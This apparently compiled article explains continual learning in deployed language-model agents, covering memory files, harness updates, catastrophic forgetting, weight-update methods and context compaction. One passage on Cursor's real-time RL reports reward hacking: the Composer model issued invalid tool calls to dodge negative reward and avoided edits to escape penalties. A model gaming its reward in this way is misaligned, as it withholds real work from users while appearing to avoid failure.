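# Continual learning in deployed language model agents through self-managed memory, context and harness

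## Agents, context windows, memory and the harness

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving from a sequence of experiences, ideally without losing what it could do before. For most of the history of neural networks, the phrase meant training the network further as new data arrived. Companies now deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as agents that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and searching the web. Such an agent can change its later behaviour without further training by editing the text that the model reads, keeping notes from one job to the next, and revising the instructions and code that surround the model.

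*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual agent design as episodic. The agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it found out. The survey contrasts this with agents whose behaviour depends on what they have kept from earlier tasks, such as a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions for weeks. The difference affects safety as well as usefulness. The designer of an episodic agent can mostly reason about one task at a time, but that is not enough once something kept from an old task can influence a new one.

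### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The output also depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training sets through many small adjustments. After release, the developer normally keeps the weights fixed, or "frozen". If a frozen model receives the same text on Monday and Friday, it gives essentially the same probabilities both times, whatever has happened in between.

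Anything the model takes into account about a particular job therefore has to be in its weights or in the text, and the context window limits the text's length. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the window as the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, for one inference call, which is one run of the model to produce a response. Recent Claude models from Anthropic have a window of 1 million tokens, enough for several long novels.

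The text a model is given can change its output a great deal. A model shown three product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", then a fourth with no label, will usually supply the missing label. This is called in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents working through linked professional assignments, traces it to work in 2020 showing that large models could take up new tasks from a few demonstrations without any change to their weights. The effect disappears when the demonstrations are removed. It is less clear why in-context learning works. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, mentions the hypothesis that as the network processes its input, it approximates gradient descent, the procedure used to adjust weights in training.

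### The agent loop

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. The page *How Claude Code works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

Suppose a developer makes that request on a Monday. The agent runs the test suite, and every test of the project's API (the interface through which other programs use it) fails with a connection error. The agent finds the relevant source files, rewrites some connection code and runs the tests again, but gets the same error. It undoes the edit, reads further and finds that these tests need Redis, a small database program, to be running on the same machine. It starts Redis, and the tests pass with no change to the code. The whole process takes twenty minutes.

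The model only produced text requesting those commands. An ordinary program ran them, added the results to the text and called the model again. The input grows with every step, so, as OpenAI notes, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. By the end of Monday's work, the window holds the request, the error messages, the contents of several files, the failed edit and the discovery about Redis. If another API test fails an hour later in the same session, the agent will probably check Redis first, which is also in-context learning, but from the agent's own experience instead of a person's examples.

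The harness, which some authors call the "scaffold", is the program around the model. Anthropic uses the word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly for everything wrapped around the model, including the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each session), accumulated memory, skill libraries and control code. This wider meaning suits the study of learning better.

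### Why the context window carries nothing over

On Friday the developer opens a new session. The machine has restarted since Monday, Redis is not running, and the same tests fail. If the harness has no lasting memory, it sends the model the system prompt, a list of tools and the new request, none of which mentions Redis. The weights and the text are the same as on Monday, so the agent is no more likely to guess the cause quickly. It may still guess faster by chance, because the software picks tokens partly at random.

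The context window is only a limit on the input and output of a single call, so calling it "memory" is misleading. An agent seems to remember within a session because the harness keeps sending the earlier text back to the model until the session ends.

The record of a session may well survive. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on disk, and users can resume an old session, which puts the old conversation back in the window. If the developer did that on Friday, the agent would have Redis in view at once. But a transcript doesn't help a new session if nobody reopens it. One session also can't run forever, because the window fills up and the harness then has to replace older text with a summary (compaction), which can lose details. Letta also argues that simply accumulating a log of experience in the window is a poor approximation of learning, because nothing in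 the log gets refined or merged.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a deployed system as learning continually only if it writes something back that influences its later behaviour. Spending extra computation on one question, e.g. by sampling many answers and choosing among them, may improve the answer but doesn't meet this requirement, because the system is the same afterwards.

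### Where a lasting change can live

Monday's discovery could go into the weights. The model's developer would train on the transcript, and the new version might check sooner for a missing local service whenever a connection fails, in any project. Training suits this general lesson better than the particular fact about one repository, and it is hard to do as often as the agent is used. Chen and colleagues call retraining after every session prohibitively expensive, and they note that fine-tuning (further training) on a handful of recent interactions erodes general abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Letta asks whose experience to train on, since a company with millions of users must either maintain a model for each of them or mix their private data into shared weights and risk leaks. In December 2025, Letta knew of one notable exception to frozen weights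 in production, a code-completion model from Cursor that learned continuously from user feedback. That model's improvements went to all users together, and no individual agent learned from its own work.

A memory store uses far fewer resources. Claude Code keeps a directory of plain text files for each project, with an index file. If the developer asks the agent to remember that the API tests need a local Redis instance (Anthropic's example), the model writes a note in that directory. At the start of Friday's session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the model can open the longer files as needed. The agent then has good reason to start Redis before its first test run.

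Without the developer's request, it is less certain that the model will save Monday's discovery. The model judges for itself what will be useful later, and Anthropic says it skips debugging fixes and anything else it can work out from the code. The notes also stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent on another laptop would start without them.

The same sentence could instead go into the project's instructions. In Claude Code, these are in a file called CLAUDE.md, which people usually write themselves and which the harness loads at the start of every session. Colleagues receive the file along with the code. Anthropic suggests adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, which in this example happens on Friday. If preparing the test environment takes eight steps instead of one, a skill is a better place for the instructions, because the harness shows the model a short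 description at the start and loads the full procedure only when it is relevant to a task.

Notes, instructions and skills written as text all affect an agent through the context window. A note saved on Monday lets the agent learn the same thing in context again on Friday by reading one line instead of spending twenty minutes working it out. The note can therefore fail in the same ways as any other text in the window. Anthropic describes both the notes and CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that compliance drops when instructions are long, vague or contradictory.

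The fix could also go in control code. The developer or the agent could write a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides, to start Redis before every test run. A new version of the test-running tool could do the same. The tests on Friday would then pass the first time, and the model may never receive any information about Redis. This is the most dependable fix but also the most rigid, because the hook will keep starting Redis after the project stops using it, until someone removes the hook.

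Hou and colleagues see a general trade-off in moving from weights to external memory, and from there to the context window. Writing takes fewer resources and the contents are easier to inspect, but recall is less stable and capacity is smaller. Letta adds that text is portable. If the developer's company switches to a different model, the note about Redis should still work, whereas a change to the old model's weights would not carry over.

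### Notation

A compact way to write all this starts from the fact that an agent's behaviour depends on two things. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for self-improving agents, expresses it as P(y | C, θ), the probability of an output y given the context C and the weights θ. Training changes θ. Edits to prompts, memories, skills and harness code change C. Chen and colleagues use a close relative of this in which the harness c takes the place of C. Given a task x, the agent produces a trajectory y, the full record of its actions and their results:

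y ~ π_θ(· | x, c)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", and π_θ is the agent's policy, i.e. the probabilities with which it takes one course of action or another. After each task comes a reward r, which in their experiments is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The experience so far, H(t), is the collection of all triples (x, y, r) up to and including task t. Learning with frozen weights is then the update

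c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t))

where f is whatever procedure turns the old harness and the experience into a new harness.

Let Monday be t = 0 and Friday t = 1. The harness c(0) contains nothing about Redis. H(0) contains one triple: the request, the twenty-minute trajectory and a reward of 1. If f adds the note, c(1) is c(0) plus one line, and Friday's trajectory comes from π_θ(· | x, c(1)), where a quick start is far more likely. If f does nothing, then c(1) = c(0), and the trajectory for the same request on Friday comes from the same distribution as Monday's. *Continual Learning Exam* gives a more general formula, in which the update takes both the weights and the stored state as input and may change either or both. The equation above is the case where θ does not change.

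The procedure f can use only part of the history, and in current methods it usually does. It also takes c(t) as an input, so the harness can contain the rules for its own revision. For example, an agent that rewrites its instructions about what to note will take different notes from then on. *Continual Learning Exam* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for lasting changes of this kind that improve how later improvements are made.

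The equation does not guarantee that c(t+1) is better than c(t). To judge whether it is, Chen and colleagues average the agent's success rate over every kind of task in the stream, at every point in the stream. A note that speeds up Friday's tests but makes the agent worse at database work can lower the score.

### What counts as continual learning

Researchers use "continual learning" in two senses. The narrow sense covers only changes to a model's weights. Hou and colleagues trace it to the field's long-unstated assumptions that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that gradient-based training on supplied data makes the updates. They regard these assumptions as products of the setting in which the field developed, not as part of its goal. The narrow sense is still in use. In *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the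 LessWrong forum, continual learning means updating the weights of a given model instance with information gathered at run time.

In the broad sense, continual learning is any persistent update during deployment, wherever it is stored, so adding a line to CLAUDE.md counts. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* also allows updates to be stored anywhere, but adds that they should aim to improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts less emphasis on avoiding forgetting and more on becoming more competent as the world changes. This sometimes requires discarding what was once correct, such as an encyclopedia fact that is now out of date.

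Some of this disagreement is only about words. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. Someone who prefers the broad sense of "continual learning" would express the same view as "continual learning mostly doesn't need weight updates." The substantive question is whether changes to the harness can achieve what changes to the weights would, and the evidence is mixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found prompt-based methods alone insufficient in most of its settings, though it tested them on a single small model. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that retained context gave the largest gain of any single approach across four benchmarks, and that adding weight updates increased the gain.

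The broad sense is more useful for deployed agents, as long as the definition still requires improvement. If the agent had given up on Monday and saved a note saying that the API tests are broken and best skipped, the note would be a persistent update, but it would make the agent worse.

### Who decides on an update

A person, a fixed program or the model itself can carry out the procedure f. The developer who types the Redis line into CLAUDE.md decides what to keep and how to word it. A program could instead save a summary of every session and retrieve the one most similar to each new task. The model decides when Claude Code saves a note that nobody asked for. The capability scale in *Continual Learning Exam* separates its two lowest tiers by whether the agent makes these decisions. At the lowest tier, predefined rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and how it reuses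 the result, while at the next tier the agent makes those choices as it works. Products such as OpenAI's Codex fall between these tiers because the memory workflow is fixed but the model chooses much of the content.

In practice the roles often mix. When a developer says "remember this", the developer decides what to save and the model chooses the wording. Claude Code's harness measures the index file after each write and, if the file is over the limit, returns an error with an instruction to shorten it. In Meta-Harness, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues test, a coding agent proposes edits to prompts, memory files and control code, and a fixed rule accepts an edit only if accuracy on a set of validation tasks goes up. The arrangement determines what check, if any, a bad lesson must pass before it reaches the next session. In Meta-Harness, the validation tasks provide that check,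 and a person who writes an instruction has at least read it. Users can inspect and edit the notes that Claude Code saves at any time, but the notes load at the start of the next session whether or not anyone has read them.

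## Learning by changing the weights, and why models forget

Training a model on Monday's transcript would store the lesson about Redis in the same weights the model uses for everything else. A standard neural network doesn't keep each fact or skill in its own set of weights, so a change that helps with connection errors can also alter how the model writes database queries or answers questions in French.

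Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this forgetting can be. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly, whereas a child who moves on to adding two can still add one. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, an early name for catastrophic forgetting.

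Large language models usually forget less completely. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost domain knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on. In another benchmark they cite, training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety behaviour. These measurements may overstate how much knowledge is lost. One group found that a model sometimes still has the knowledge but stops applying it to the old task, and that freezing the lower layers of the network largely prevents this.

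### Why gradient descent causes forgetting

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the current data. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Old tasks affect these steps only if the loss includes their data.

A model with only two weights, w1 and w2, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the losses on tasks A and B are

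L_A = (w1 − 1)²
L_B = (w1 + w2 + 1)²

The model has learned A and is at (1, 0), where A's loss is 0 and B's is 4. The slope of L_B is 2(w1 + w2 + 1) for both weights, which is 4 when training on B begins. With a step size of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.4, to (0.6, −0.4). B's loss drops to 1.44, and A's rises to 0.16. Every later step also lowers the two weights by equal amounts, so the model moves in a straight line to (0, −1), where B's loss is 0 and A's is 1.

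The two tasks are compatible. Any pair of weights that adds up to −1 solves B, and one such pair, (1, −2), also solves A. Gradient descent ends at (0, −1) instead because that pair is nearer to the starting point and the loss doesn't include A. If B's loss were (w1 + 1)², no pair would solve both tasks and some forgetting would be unavoidable. A model with billions of weights usually has many ways to solve a new task, so researchers hope that better training can avoid much of the forgetting.

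### Penalising changes to important weights

One remedy is to make it costly to move the weights that matter to A. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. Training on B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's outputs on A with respect to weight i. It is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the model's behaviour on A.

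In the example, w2 has no effect on A, so F₂ = 0. If A's loss is a negative log-probability (give or take a constant), F₁ = 2. The total becomes

(w1 + w2 + 1)² + λ(w1 − 1)²

which is zero only at (1, −2). The first step is the same as before, because the penalty is zero at the start. After that the penalty holds w1 back and eventually returns it to 1, while w2 goes on falling to −2. Both losses end at 0.

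The weighting by Fᵢ is essential. A penalty of (w1 − 1)² + w2², which treats both weights alike, would keep the model on the original straight line and stop it at (1/3, −2/3), where each task would have a loss of 0.44.

Hou and colleagues describe the Bayesian reasoning behind such penalties. What the model learned from A becomes the prior for learning B. EWC approximates that prior with a bell curve centered on the old weights, narrow for weights with a large Fᵢ. This approximation is exact in the two-weight example but rough in a real network, where the effect of one weight depends on many others. EWC also needs an extra pass over A's data to estimate Fᵢ, and it stores two additional numbers for every weight, which takes a lot of storage for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

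### Replay, adapters and sparse memories

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example, this means minimising L_A + L_B, which again leads to (1, −2). Hou and colleagues report that replaying a small amount of the original training text and temporarily raising the learning rate let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn new collections of text with almost no drop in performance on the old ones.

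Replay protects only what the stored examples cover, and training on them takes extra computation. The trainer must also have the old data and be allowed to keep it. A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model rarely has the original training set, and users may not want their old sessions stored for replay. A model can generate substitutes for missing examples, but these will reproduce its existing mistakes.

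Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged. For each large matrix of weights W, training adjusts two thin matrices B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter, meaning B and A together, has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

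Removing a LoRA adapter restores the old model exactly. While the adapter is attached, it affects old tasks as well as new ones, and nothing in LoRA steers the update away from changes that harm the old tasks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA learned less of the new material but also forgot less of the old.

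Sparse memory fine-tuning confines each update to a small part of the model. Jessy Lin and colleagues developed it in 2025 for models with a memory layer, a large table of vectors from which the model looks up a few for each token. To learn a new text, the method trains only the table entries that the text activates much more than ordinary training text does.

Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts from one set of trivia questions and then tested it on another set, Natural Questions. Its score on the second set fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although it learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a model with memory layers, which most released models lack. The test also favoured this method, because memory layers work like a lookup table, which suits separate facts better than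 a skill such as debugging.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The source of the training data also matters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Data are "on-policy" if they come from the model in its current state.

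Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. They trained separate copies on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and measured performance on six unrelated benchmarks. RL raised accuracy on the new task with hardly any change in the benchmark scores, while SFT reached similar accuracy only with a substantial drop in them. The difference was largest in mathematics.

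Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's behaviour π has moved from the original model's behaviour π₀. For a prompt x, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The sum runs over possible outputs y. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model has become unlikely to give answers that the old one favoured. The divergence, averaged over prompts from the *new* task, predicted how much a model would forget. In a toy experiment with pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), regardless of training method. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

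The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.34 in the toy experiment. Weighting the distance by Fisher information, as EWC does, raised R² only to 0.58. Distance is also a poor predictor in the two-weight example, where the solution that forgets nothing is farther from the start than the one that forgets A.

The toy experiment also shows why on-policy training keeps the divergence small. The network had to indicate whether a digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. If the network is shown a 4 and already tends to answer "4", on-policy training rewards that answer and makes it more likely. The SFT label might instead be "8", which is just as correct but requires a much larger change in behaviour.

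To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels that would change the network's behaviour least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the data it trained on, and SFT can gain the same advantage with suitable data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to on-policy data, based on comparisons across several tasks, model sizes and model families. By this reasoning, training an agent on its own trajectories should cause less forgetting than training it on web pages or another agent's trajectories.

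Both comparisons focused mainly on what a model loses when it learns something new, but a deployed model would have to learn many things in succession. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model with 4 billion weights on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the model initially did poorly, so that it would have plenty to learn and was less likely to have seen similar material.

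The table shows the model's average accuracy on the tasks, measured just after it trained on each one and again at the end of the sequence. GRPO, Dr.GRPO and GSPO are standard RL algorithms.

| Training method | Just after each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
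| Dr.GRPO | 55.29 | 44.70 | 10.59 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but the losses were serious. After the full sequence, the model trained with GRPO scored 15% on navigation, down from 21% before any training. Across 11 benchmarks outside the five tasks, the average score fell from 59.5% for the original model to between 51% and 53% after standard RL and to 45% after SFT.

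Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour has moved on the *old* tasks, so KL divergence measured on the new task is a good proxy only if the new task resembles the old ones. They prove that the expected reward on an old task can fall by at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token on that task. This guarantee is weak for long responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, D would have to stay below 0.00002 for the bound to rule out a drop of more than 0.1.

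The table only partly supports their objection, because GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task retained more than plain GRPO. Luo and colleagues report that this benefit was inconsistent across model sizes and that the penalty always reduced how much the model learned.

The paper's own method, CPO, is similar to EWC but takes less computation. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, on the assumption that the task depends on them, and penalises further changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.15%, about the same as GSPO, so the choice of weights matters a great deal, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had supposed. However, the set of protected weights grows with every task, and a sequence of five tasks can't show whether a model could still learn after hundreds.

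### Models that write their own training data

These experiments all began with prepared tasks and a way to mark the answers. A deployed agent mostly encounters raw material such as documents, error messages and conversations. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to address this difference with SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data.

Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. The system fine-tunes the model on this text with LoRA, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. An outer RL loop rewards the model for self-edits that lead to more correct answers.

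Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passages alone, so fine-tuning on the raw text barely helped. Adding statements that the model wrote before any RL raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of RL on writing better self-edits, training on its statements raised the score to 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

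The outer loop takes a lot of compute because the system must fine-tune and test a model to judge each candidate self-edit, which took 30 to 45 seconds. The loop also requires questions with known answers. SEAL helps a model take in new material, but when Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, performance on the earlier passages declined.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes changing the architecture. In an ordinary language model, the context changes at every token while the weights stay frozen. Their experimental model, Hope, has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Fast blocks can absorb recent information while slow ones preserve older knowledge. At sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope predicted text better than comparable standard models and did somewhat better on common-sense reasoning tests.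 These results are encouraging for the architecture, but they give little evidence about whether such a model could learn a job over several months.

A related proposal, *Language Models Need Sleep*, adds offline periods in which a model moves what it has learned in context into longer-lasting weights. The model then "dreams" by generating synthetic examples and training on them. This form of replay doesn't require keeping the original data, but it depends on the quality of the generated examples.

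### Why few products train after each session

Even if models didn't forget, it would be hard to turn one session into a good weight update. If training reinforced Monday's whole trajectory because the tests eventually passed, it would encourage the useless edit to the connection code along with the discovery about Redis.

Longer tasks make this worse. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a written version of a talk by Lee Robinson of the coding company Cursor, explains that a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell from the outcome which decision was at fault. Cursor's partial solution is to insert a hint where the model went wrong, such as a reminder of the available tools, and train the model towards what it would have done with the hint. Someone or something still has to find the mistake and write the hint. Many sessions also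 end without a test result, when the user closes the window.

Every weight update can also damage an unrelated ability, and the damage shows up only if someone tests that ability. Developers normally prepare training data carefully and evaluate a new model at length before release, but Letta argues that they can't repeat this process whenever an agent needs to learn something. A bad line in a notes file is easier to see and delete, although text memories have forgetting problems of their own.

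Separate weights for each user would be costly to store and serve. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so copies for a million users would need 140 petabytes. A server also couldn't run one shared copy for many users at once. LoRA makes separate weights far more practical, since an adapter 0.4% of the model's size takes up about half a gigabyte. But the provider would still need to check a million adapters for regressions, and retrain them all when it replaced the underlying model. Storing lessons as text avoids most of this work, and some experimental systems combine the two approaches.

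### Cursor's training on production data

Cursor has come closest to continual weight updates in a widely used agent. It extended the method behind Tab, its code-completion model, to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an update cycle that took about five hours, so the company could release several new versions in a day.

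Each cycle began with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version. Cursor converted the users' responses into rewards, adjusted all of the model's weights and ran a set of tests for regressions. If there were no significant regressions, Cursor released the new version to users. The short cycle also kept the data almost entirely on-policy, since the model being trained had only just produced it.

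In a comparison with randomly assigned users, the method increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the figures don't measure how well the model kept its less common abilities over many updates. Each cycle needs billions of tokens because, according to Jackson and colleagues, the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. The method therefore can't learn from a single developer's day of work. As with Tab, all users received the same improvements, and Cursor was only exploring versions for particular organisations.

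Training on live data also let the model exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor initially discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A training loop that runs every five hours can spread a bad habit quickly, but it also exposes the habit to users and engineers who may catch it.

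SpaceX later bought Cursor, completing the $60 billion purchase in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. On November 30, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product was now called Grok Build and had kept its agent harness, but *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) described a rebuilt agent architecture.

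Cursor still trains on what its users do. It says the training data for Grok 4.5, its first joint model with SpaceX's AI division, included trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and agents. According to Robinson, the company also uses feedback from users to choose evaluations and harder practice tasks for the next model. This process is slower, since the lessons reach users with a new release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours but doesn't mention updates every few hours, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running.

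## Managing the context window during a task

Even Cursor's five-hour training loop is too slow to help an agent in the middle of a task. What the agent can learn from its first hour of work depends on how much of that work is still in its context window.

### Why text can't simply accumulate

If an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, and every file it opens or command it runs returns 4,000 tokens, fifty results fill the window, without counting the system prompt or the model's own output. The harness sends the whole text with every call, so the model processes 4,000 tokens after the first result, 8,000 after the second, and a total of 5.1 million by the fiftieth. Servers can reuse earlier computation, which reduces the work needed for most of these tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

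Long inputs also make models less accurate. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about documents with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, built for inputs of up to 1 million tokens, answered 60% of the questions correctly at 7,000 tokens, 38% at 224,000 and none at 896,000. That model dates from early 2025, and newer ones probably lose accuracy more slowly as inputs grow.

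### Automatic compaction

Most coding agents deal with a full context window through compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the text reaches a limit, typically 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far. The harness then starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The model writes the summary but does not choose when to write it or which text it replaces.

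In the example, a 5,000-token summary frees 195,000 tokens, enough for 48 more results, but it has only about 100 tokens for each result it replaces. If the agent has been repairing the tests that need Redis, a reasonable summary will mention Redis and list the files the agent changed. It will probably leave out the exact error messages and most of the reasoning behind the failed edit. The agent can run the tests again to see the errors, but it can't recover the reasoning, or a remark the developer made an hour ago about leaving the billing code alone, unless the summary includes them.

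Salle and colleagues tested how the token limit that triggers compaction affects performance on three sets of long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from their observed behaviour, and training small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with 1-million-token windows, did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on the papers with a high limit and 0.38 with the lowest one. The experiment used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

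More elaborate compaction didn't help. When the researchers saved the complete history to a file that the agent could consult later, the two newer models showed no clear change on the papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points but had no such effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues argue that these benchmarks are forgiving because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work on disk.

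### Clearing old tool results

Tool results usually take up most of the window, so a harness can free space by deleting old ones and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. In the example, it would keep ten results and clear forty, freeing almost 160,000 tokens. That is less than a summary frees, but everything the user and the model wrote stays word for word. The harness follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't need to call a model.

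Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing improved performance on an internal test of search agents by 29% alone and by 39% with a tool for keeping notes in files. In a 100-turn web-search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the window. Salle and colleagues found no such gain when they added clearing to ordinary compaction. Anthropic doesn't specify its baseline, but if it didn't include compaction, clearing had much more room to improve performance.

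A rule based on age treats an old result the same way whether it is worthless or contains the only copy of a web address the agent will need again. Later methods rely more on a model to decide what to keep.

### Moving text between the window and storage

In 2023, Charles Packer and colleagues proposed MemGPT, which copied how an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. The model could call functions to save text outside the window, search for it and bring it back. When the window was nearly full, the harness warned the model so it could save important facts before the oldest messages moved to storage. Shao, Shen and colleagues note in *Context Language Models* (2026) that the model could edit only one fixed-size block of the live context. Packer later co-founded Letta to develop the idea.

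Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-GC*, use a second model to decide what the agent no longer needs. The harness gives every user request and tool result an identifier, and the second model reads a copy of the history and proposes one of three actions for the items it wants to shorten:

- "Fold" moves the exact text to a file and leaves a pointer, so the agent can restore it.
- "Mask" cuts the repetitive middle of an item such as a long log.
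- "Prune" deletes an item with no guarantee of recovery.

The harness first applies the plan to a copy and rejects any change to the latest turn. This check is necessary because the three planning models in the study tried to alter that turn in 4% to 8% of their plans.

Hao and colleagues tested Self-GC by replaying 332 real sessions from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media company, and stopping each one partway through. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the shortened history still had every detail that the rest of the real session used. With the best planning model, Self-GC removed 34% of the text and kept all those details in 94.6% of sessions. Folding the oldest turns removed 40% and kept them in 87.5%, while deleting tool results removed 48% and kept them in 77.7%. Some of Self-GC's advantage may come from removing less text. The test didn't check whether the agent would have finished its task.

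The best fixed rule depended on the kind of work. An agent that loses a build log can rerun the build, but in office work a short tool result may be the only record of a figure.

### Learning what to keep

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose what to retain, because it is hard to write instructions that anticipate every task. Their system, MemAgent, reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one. At the end, it answers a question using only the question and the final memory. The model never needs a window of more than 8,000 tokens, however long the document is.

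A document of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 overwrites of the memory, and nobody labels which ones are good. The reward depends only on the final answer and is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Every overwrite in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training makes all the overwrites in the successful attempt more likely, including some poor ones. Over many questions, though, memories that keep the relevant facts lead to correct answers more often, so the model learns to write them.

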